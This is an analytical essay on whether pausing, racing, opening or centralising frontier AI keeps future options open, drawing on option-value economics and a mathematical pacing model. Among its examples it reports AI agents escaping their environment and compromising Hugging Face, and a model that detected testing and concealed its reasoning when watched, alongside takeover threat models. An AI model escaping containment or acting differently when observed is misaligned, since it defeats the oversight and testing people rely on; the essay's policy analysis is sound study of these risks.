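# Which AI strategies keep future options open? The dispute over pausing, leading, opening and centralising

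## What it means to keep options open, and who claims to be doing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build these systems by training models with very large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how fast this development should proceed, who should do it, and who should have access to the results.

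Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how useful or how dangerous the next AI systems will be. Because nobody can predict this with confidence, people on nearly every side argue for the course that leaves the most room to choose again later, but they use this criterion to defend opposite actions. There are roughly five positions.

- Those who would slow or pause development argue that nobody could call back a system that had escaped human control, so it is safer to stop first; MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely default outcome, calls for an international "off switch" and then, probably, for using it.
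- Those who would keep a lead over rivals argue that a country that falls behind loses its say in everything that follows, or as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."
- Those who would publish open weights, the model parameters that anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify, argue that wide access stops a few companies or governments from deciding for everybody else.
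- Those who would build one joint project, a single organisation that develops frontier AI for several companies or states, argue that competitors in a race cannot afford to stop and that a single builder can.
- Those who would first equip governments to act want to avoid heavy regulation now and build up the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate later; Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want democratic governments to have "as many options as possible".

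Some proposals do not fit under one heading. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to bar private companies from the most advanced work and run its own project, which combines the aim of keeping a lead with the aim of having a single builder. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid closed and centralised development, but he proposes to do so by speeding up technologies that favour defence. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare in the same way whichever of the two men turns out to be right.

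Each camp also tends to think that the others are closing options. MIRI expects that a US race to superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at any task) would leave the AI systems themselves in power, even if the United States won. Winter and Bullock worry about rules written too early, because regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist. Both worry about lock-in, a state of affairs that is impossible or prohibitively difficult for later people to change, but they disagree about what would cause it.

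### Where the idea comes from

Economists define option value as the extra worth a course of action has because it leaves a later, better-informed choice available. The idea took shape in two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect whether to go ahead with a damaging activity. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity in certain important cases. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He argued that a planner who replaces the uncertain future value of a forest with its average will cut down forests too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

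The reasoning is easiest to follow in the two-period model that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses to restate it. A planner can develop a tract of land today or leave it alone. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns what development and preservation are each worth. Call these two uncertain values D and P, and write E for an expected (probability-weighted) value. A planner who keeps the land, learns, and then picks the better use can expect E[max(D, P)] in the second period. A planner who settles the matter today on the basis of averages can expect only max(E[D], E[P]). The option value is the difference:

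E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

This quantity is never negative, since a person who chooses after seeing the facts can always make the choice they would have made beforehand. It also does not depend on risk aversion, which separates option value from ordinary caution. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should still give something up for the chance to decide later.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same conclusion by studying business investment in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a firm can build a widget factory at a cost it can't recover. The price of widgets will go up or down next year and then stay there. The firm is like the holder of a call option, who has the right but not the duty to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up that right, so the firm should count the lost right among the costs of building.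 Fisher substituted the terms of the land model into the factory model and obtained the same formula. He explains that the two models describe the same thing, because postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting, and the information has value only if the decision-maker is still free to postpone.

### Build now or wait: an example

An invented example shows how much those provisos matter. A developer can build a powerful new system today. There is a 60% chance that the system turns out well, worth +100, and a 40% chance that it does lasting harm, worth −100. Waiting reduces the value of any outcome by 10 because benefits are delayed. If the developer learns which case holds while waiting, it builds only in the good case and otherwise gets 0, before that deduction. The last row of the table adds a 50% chance that a rival acts during the wait and takes the decision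 away, leaving the developer at −60 before the same deduction.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then decide | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 20 − 10 | 10 |
| Wait and learn, with a 50% chance that a rival takes the choice away | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−60) − 10 | −10 |

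A conventional cost-benefit study would approve building now, because the expected gain of 20 is more than zero. Learning first raises the developer's expected gain from 20 to 60, so the chance to learn is worth 40, well above its price of 10. In the bottom two rows, this advantage disappears. Waiting is worthwhile only if the step cannot be undone, it provides new information, and the choice is still available afterwards.

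The case for waiting depends first on irreversibility. If the developer could switch off a bad system and recover the whole loss, building now would be worth 60 and waiting only 50. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the permanent part of the loss exceeds 25. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that permanence is often a matter of degree, since a new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one, though with a different ecology. Both options in a decision can also have permanent effects. In the chapter's example, climate policy, money spent on emission cuts cannot be recovered, and warming during a delay may be permanent too.

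The same complication applies to AI. Delay looks like the reversible choice if the main danger is an uncontrollable system. It looks less reversible if, as Winter and Bullock think, powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, because a catastrophe that an earlier system would have prevented is as permanent as one caused by a system built too hastily.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the developer isn't certain to learn which case holds. If the chance of finding out were one in four, and the developer built anyway when the inquiry failed, waiting would do exactly as well as building now. With a lower chance it would do worse, and the OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing where no inquiry can resolve the ignorance. It also matters where the knowledge comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, observes that in the original model information arrives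 with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That seems to fit a forest whose species biologists can go on cataloguing, but it is much less obvious for AI. MIRI expects a long moratorium to give researchers time to understand AI systems well enough to solve the safety problems. If that understanding comes mostly from building and studying more capable systems, a halt would stop some of the learning that is supposed to justify it.

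The rival matters most when losing the choice would be very bad for the developer. With the numbers in the table, waiting beats building only while the chance of losing the choice stays below 25%. If a rival's success left the developer at zero instead of −60, that threshold would rise to 50%. So two people can agree on how likely a rival is to move and still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how bad it would be to come second. The calculation also assumes that building first ends the contest. If the rival would go ahead anyway, the developer gains less from building early than the table suggests.

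The classic result assumes a single decision-maker who holds the option alone, so it leaves all of this out. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes that fear that a rival will move first tends to weaken the value of waiting and can remove it, although in her model of two firms competing for one patent, rivalry sometimes lengthens the delay. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes that in a race with a large prize for the winner, the prospect of coming second "compresses the value of waiting".

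There are two further reasons for care in applying the theory to AI. First, it deals most cleanly with all-or-nothing decisions about a single project, while AI policy involves several mutually exclusive courses. This can strengthen the case for waiting. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, found that an investor who must pick one of two projects should sometimes wait even when either project alone would be worth starting at once. Second, option value may be real but small. The OECD chapter describes an estimate for tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For AI, too, much of the answer will depend on how large one assumes the stakes to be, and there is no agreed way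 to measure them.

### Whose options, and which ones

Those who want to keep options open also differ on whose options they mean. MIRI means humanity's, and asks whether people could collectively stop if they wanted to. Bessent is concerned with the United States, and Winter and Bullock with democratic governments. Supporters of open weights usually think of the user, small company or smaller state that would otherwise depend on whatever a large developer agrees to sell. A company that considers holding back a model has its own position to think about, which differs from its home government's.

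Giving an option to one of these holders often means taking one from another. An international off switch would give humanity the ability to halt but take away each company's freedom to build as it likes. Publishing a model's weights lets every recipient run and alter the model, but it removes everyone's ability to withdraw it, including the publisher's, since nobody can recall all the copies. A claim that a policy "keeps options open" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out whose options those are.

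Anyone who claims to keep options open also has to name the option. Four come up repeatedly in the AI debate: stopping development, building a more capable system, leaving an arrangement, and deciding later what values society should live by. Keeping one does not guarantee keeping the others. A state that joins a common project and disbands its own research teams may keep a legal right to leave but lose the practical means to do so. A country that wins a race keeps its ability to build, and perhaps gains the power to fix the terms on which everyone else lives. MIRI concedes that its own side faces a version of this problem. It thinks any safe path requires coordination, which puts control in fewer hands and so raises the risk of authoritarian lock-in. It considers the risk relatively low if many countries build the off switch together, and more severe if a halt comes after one country has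 gained a decisive advantage.

Having an option is different from using it, and two camps that seem far apart both propose that governments prepare powers they may never use. MIRI argues that countries could build the off switch (the monitoring, legal powers and institutions) before they agree that a halt is necessary. Winter and Bullock want governments to acquire information and authority before they know whether they will need to regulate. They disagree with MIRI about what should happen in the meantime. MIRI regards a global halt as the only sufficient response, while Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier development is bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future.

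Both also point out that some options lapse if nobody acts, which means that doing nothing is not a neutral way to keep options open. MIRI sees control over advanced chips as a promising way to enforce a halt because the supply chain is brittle, but expects it to become much less promising if the supply chain expands before controls are in place. Winter and Bullock note that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is plain will probably start too late.

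### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

For years this argument was largely about hypothetical systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Within about a week in early September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and reported that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Axios reported alarm among the people closest to the work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring (making systems pursue intended goals, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment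 science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

The Hugging Face breach is evidence that agents can get outside the limits their developer set, but not of irreversible harm. The use of AI in AI research may matter more for the value of waiting. If advances come more quickly, a pause of a given length gives up more ground to a rival, but it may also be more useful to people trying to understand the systems before the next step. There is also some reason to be suspicious of the warnings. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits, which are hard to reconcile with its calls for outside restraint. But the leaders who want someone to slow the whole field and the Treasury secretary who says the United States cannot pause both assume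 that one party slowing down alone would risk losing its place. They disagree about whether the others could be brought to slow down too.

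## The case for slowing or pausing

The argument for delay starts from the premise that losing control of an AI system may be irreversible, while a developer who waits can still build the system later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, large cyberattacks and even new biological weapons, but they do not think it could recover from AI systems able to disempower it permanently. They expect the hardest problems of control to appear only in systems about that capable.

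If they are right, building can't be undone but waiting can, as with the forest in the land model. Advocates of delay expect the extra time to let researchers learn how to make AI systems do what people intend, and to give the public a chance to deliberate about how to use them.

It is nearly self-evident that humanity as a whole can build a system later, but much less so for a company with rivals close behind. The claim that nobody could recall a dangerous system is a forecast. No one was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This extrapolation from one incident and the recent speed of progress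 is a reason to take irreversibility seriously, but it doesn't establish that a dangerous system would be impossible to recall.

### Prohibition, preparation and pacing

People who want to slow AI down are asking for at least three different things. The strictest is a ban until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. As Scher and colleagues report, the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

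Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted the treaty that such a ban would need. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low, since by the draft's figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public, took about four times as much.

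People could keep using existing models. Better algorithms can raise capability without larger training runs, so the coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, so nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

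The halt could last for decades. Its drafters acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and open some paths to authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse.

A more modest proposal is to build the means of slowing down without yet using them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, writing for the think tank Institute for Progress, read the letter as a case for building an option. Because they are unsure how serious the risk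 is, they favour "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be overblown. This is close to a textbook example of option value, though somebody would still have to decide when to use the tools.

Amodei wants to go further than preparation and to stop well short of prohibition. Pacing, as he defines it, does not halt training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His September essay has three steps:

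- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its staff, models and training processes, much like the access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

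In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and general rules for pacing the frontier. He also asks for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Under this limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. In a short unilateral slowdown, Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by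 at least six weeks.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position on a pause that everyone observed is less clear. In September he set out four levels of possible agreement with China, the highest of which was a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If he thinks it would, his dispute with the prohibitionists is mostly about whether rivals would comply.

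The dispute over how long to pause probably also reflects a disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful engineering can make the risks very small and that an extra year or two would help greatly. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and note that developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from persuading models to ignore their safeguards. On their view a 90-day wait would make almost no difference, while on Amodei's a halt of decades would sacrifice a great deal to gain a year or two of research. Mowshowitz says the November essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it couldn't.

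### Whether waiting teaches anything

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models, by contrast, as an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the extra time now: more reliable day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and more thorough testing.

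Someone who wants a full pause can accept this point and use it to support their own case. If today's models contain far more insight than anyone has extracted, researchers could learn nearly as much if development stopped at today's level. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and researchers could keep studying the existing ones.

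Time is useful to governments as well as to laboratories. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder the longer governments delay an agreement, because the chip supply chain will expand, as MIRI warned, and because AI systems may speed up AI research. By that reasoning, a government would have found it easier to start building a monitoring system in 2023 than now, even if laboratories could learn little from the models of the day.

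This second answer supports preparation more directly than a pause, since governments can build the off switch while companies go on training models.

Neither side has much evidence about how quickly extra time improves safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models pacing mathematically, observes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Stronger models also appear harder to study in some respects. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. If this continues, waiting for more capable models may give researchers richer material to study but less reliable ways of studying it.

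The draft treaty would stop some safety research. Researchers could not test a safety method by training a model above the compute limit, and some machine-learning research would be illegal at any scale. Whether that matters depends on how much of the remaining safety work needs new frontier models. This is the real disagreement between Amodei's argument about 2023 and the prohibitionists' reply to it.

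### State risk and step risk

Delay can be dangerous if existing systems are dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in 2014, and Gan builds his model on this distinction. State risk is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates with every month the system operates. Step risk is the danger of building the next, stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Gan compares the two to mountaineering, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed carry separate dangers.

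A pause removes step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues. Slowing down spreads the same climb over more days, so it leaves step risk unchanged and adds state risk. On this accounting, delay without learning makes things slightly worse. It helps only if safety research during the delay makes the later climb less dangerous. Gan writes the monthly hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives, as

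hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk per month, k is the step risk per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. More knowledge scales down both kinds of risk.

The value of pausing for one month then follows from a short calculation. Let A be all the hazard still ahead, m the knowledge gained in a month, and w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. A month of research removes roughly a fraction m of everything ahead, and costs w in exposure:

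value of a month = m × A − w

Gan quantifies this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, covering the 18 months from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start, a month of research adds 0.086 to knowledge and the loss from a month of waiting is only about 0.002, so the month's net benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points.

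A month of pausing is worth less the later it comes. If safety research keeps its usual share of compute during the pause, the value turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The date shifts somewhat depending on how the company uses its chips during the pause. The last starting value in the table follows from Gan's formula.

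| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of a month at the start | Month at which the value turns negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 1 | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Safety research also gets the compute freed from capability research | 2.16 | 0.255 | 16.7 |
| All compute serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 14.8 |

Gan says his numbers illustrate what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and are not estimates. He derives the productivity of safety research from the group's judgment that a regime of outside risk assessment and government limits would cut the 75% to about 40%, and he models that regime as a 12-month pause. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and cannot be evidence that it does.

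The change of sign also results partly from how the analysis is set up. Gan's main version stops counting danger at month 18, so the remaining hazard falls to zero as that date approaches, while the current model remains dangerous. Some late pause must therefore be harmful, whatever the other numbers are. If danger continued after month 18, new knowledge could still reduce it, and a late pause would look better.

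Assuming a risk far below 75% reduces the benefit of waiting but does not change the date when waiting becomes harmful. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Scaling the whole scenario down to 10%, with research equally productive, reduces the value of a month's pause at the start to just under one percentage point. It reduces the danger of standing still in the same proportion, so the value turns negative at the same time. The date depends more on the split between state risk and step risk, which Gan simply assumes is even. If all the danger came from building the next system, a pause would add no risk, however late it came. Dangers outside the model would make the date earlier, because every month without powerful AI carries the further state risk of a pandemic or nuclear war that it could prevent.

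### What pacing can promise

Pacing proposals usually promise both to keep danger below some level and to avoid falling too far behind a rival. Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both. He uses a ceiling of about 1.6% on each company's monthly hazard and a maximum delay of 12 months, the time in which the AI Futures Project thinks a rival could catch up.

In his scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve its hazard almost six times. At the assumed productivity, with every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company cannot meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month deadline under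 any rule.

He also describes a plan that comes close to this limit. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development schedule. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, it can do the same capability research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The plan works if research productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, and at that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. This version of pacing achieves a great deal in the model, but the regulator has to commit to it before knowing whether research is productive enough, and the result depends on the company obeying.

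### Whether a later pause is worth more

Amodei's remark about bacteria is an instance of a broader argument for delaying a pause. According to Gan, Bostrom's 2026 work includes a multi-phase model in which a later pause can be more valuable, because stronger AI systems can make safety research more productive. During a pause that comes too early, researchers have only weaker systems to study and learn little from them.

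Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research. If productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value, it is best to start immediately, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately is still best if productivity triples over the period. If instead half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete as models advance, the best time to start is month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. Waiting helps noticeably only if productivity triples and half the knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting immediately.

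Bostrom's effect therefore still appears in the model, but good timing gains only three percentage points, and bad timing could lose much more. In the main scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A government that planned to pause at the ideal moment would have to recognise that moment while progress was speeding up, and then act within weeks. This is a reason to have the machinery for a pause ready early, even if Bostrom is right that the pause itself should come later. A much steeper rise in productivity than Gan's threefold one could change the comparison, and Amodei's account of the difference between 2023 and 2026 suggests that he has a steeper rise in mind.

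### The cost of delayed benefits

Delay also postpones any good the next systems would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For patients who die because a cure was delayed, the harm is as irreversible as anything the prohibitionists fear.

Rodriguez answers that slowing frontier development would not take away the AI that people already have. Businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, which she thinks could transform science and medicine on their own. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a pause would mean losing tools like ChatGPT. It is weaker for benefits that only a stronger system could deliver, and nobody knows what share of AI's benefits those are.

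In Gan's model, the plan that begins with a year of safety research loses 13% of the value customers would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If the regulator could be confident that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1% of the five-year value. Much of the loss under the longer plan therefore comes from uncertainty about how well safety research works. These figures cover services to customers but do not put a value on lives, and Gan does not weigh them against the risk of catastrophe.

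*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, objects on different grounds. It argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet, that people can remain in control of it without drastic measures, and that large economic effects will take decades. If so, interventions premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse, because the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. The essay recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience instead. This is a serious objection to the draft treaty, which would restrict research and chip ownership to prevent a danger that might not exist. It is a weaker objection to the July letter, whose signatories want tools that governments could leave unused. It also somewhat weakens the complaint about lost benefits, since a year's delay at the frontier matters less if society needs decades to absorb the AI it already has.

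### Whether a pause would end

A pause keeps an option open only if somebody can end it, and it could plausibly become permanent. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams. The conditions in the Future of Life Institute's statement are also hard to meet. Scientists rarely reach broad consensus about a technology that nobody is allowed to build, and a minority opposed to AI on any terms could keep disputing that the public had accepted it.

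Scher and colleagues partly answer this through the design of their treaty. The parties could change its compute thresholds after it takes effect, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the treaty stays flexible. Amodei's delays have time limits. Anthropic's six-week postponement runs to January, although Freedom Bunker reports that the company will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough. A qualified agency could also extend the proposed delay of 60 to 90 days.

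How much this fear should count depends on how likely a ban is to become permanent. In the invented example of the previous section, building at once was worth 20, and waiting to learn was worth 50. Suppose the ban has a probability p of never lifting, in which case the developer gets 0 instead of 100 even in the good case, before the deduction of 10 for delay. Waiting is then worth 60 × (1 − p) − 10, which is more than 20 as long as p is below one half. The threshold falls if the benefits forgone are larger or the feared harm is smaller, but a modest risk of permanence doesn't defeat the argument for waiting. Unlike extinction, a ban is reversible, because a parliament can repeal it, however slowly. The comparison is closer if the institutions that enforce a halt could become a tool of permanent political control, a risk that MIRI concedes.

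### Who sets the pace

Many critics of Amodei accept that something should slow AI down but object to his part in deciding how. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to regulate it, and argues that each of his proposals benefits the company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint, adding that rules which established companies can afford would stifle new ones. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, voiced a related suspicion, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

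*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law could treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei has asked the government for a waiver, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse".

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) usefully sorts the proposals by whom they bind. Admitting embedded evaluators requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy and managerial freedom, so its promise to do so is credible. Common limits and a treaty would also bind competitors, which makes the company's interest harder to tell apart from the public's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected in September that the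 only thing Anthropic would do alone was let others watch, and that real slowing always depended on someone else. The six-week delay in November slightly weakens that objection.

Karpf doubts that even the evaluators will be effective, because they lack the government backing that gives bank supervisors influence, and a company can withdraw their access whenever it chooses. He also expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the firms they watch, and well-paid ones to depend on those firms for their salaries. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Mowshowitz, who praised the original commitment, says the companies have not granted the full access they promised.

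Amodei replies that he does not want companies to have the final say. His September essay calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI development. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. These positions are hard to explain simply as an attempt at regulatory capture, although a company can favour strict rules and still shape them to suit itself. Self-interest would not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the standards and to choose and pay the evaluators.

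Handing the decision to governments raises the same question. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. The draft treaty would take the decision away from companies altogether and give it to an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China. Other countries would have to follow limits set by a council they might never join.

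## The case for keeping a lead over rivals

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, but not so much that the United States loses its lead in AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will pull ahead. People who reason this way think a leader can use some of its lead time for testing and safety research and still be first, while a follower that stops to be careful falls further behind. They also expect whoever is ahead to set the rules for everyone else.

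Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the leading country may have to pause for about six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems are safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so he expects it to keep racing.

### How the argument developed

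Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He has little faith in a treaty, because each side would fear that the other would agree to hold back and then advance secretly or suddenly. He therefore wants an alliance of democracies to stay well ahead, use part of its lead to get safety right, and enforce safety norms on everyone else, as he thinks the United States did with nuclear weapons.

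Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment, and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that this made restricting chip exports even more important. When ChinaTalk asked how that fitted with his earlier warnings about racing, he said the two positions were compatible because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries. At Davos in January 2026, he said that American companies could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I.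 Integration* (2026).

The most detailed version of this case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In the first, the US government tightens its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules for AI. In the second, it leaves loopholes in the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then puts its models to use faster, gains military and commercial ground, and supplies cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic thinks policy in 2026 will largely determine which future happens.

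American officials have argued for a lead more bluntly. Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. David Sacks, until recently his adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Neither remark includes Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead, which was to have time to spend on safety.

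### Two claims that need separate evidence

The argument depends on two claims, that a Chinese lead would close options for everybody else and that the United States would use its own lead to keep options open. Someone who accepts the first claim but doubts the second has a reason to fear losing the race but much less reason to expect good things from winning it.

Evidence for the first claim comes mainly from how the Chinese government already behaves. Anthropic points to facial recognition, biometric data collection and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, and to AI-assisted censorship and hacking. It argues that the need for people to carry out surveillance and arrests has always limited authoritarian rule, and that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with AI-controlled police and soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt, and so might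 lock in their power permanently.

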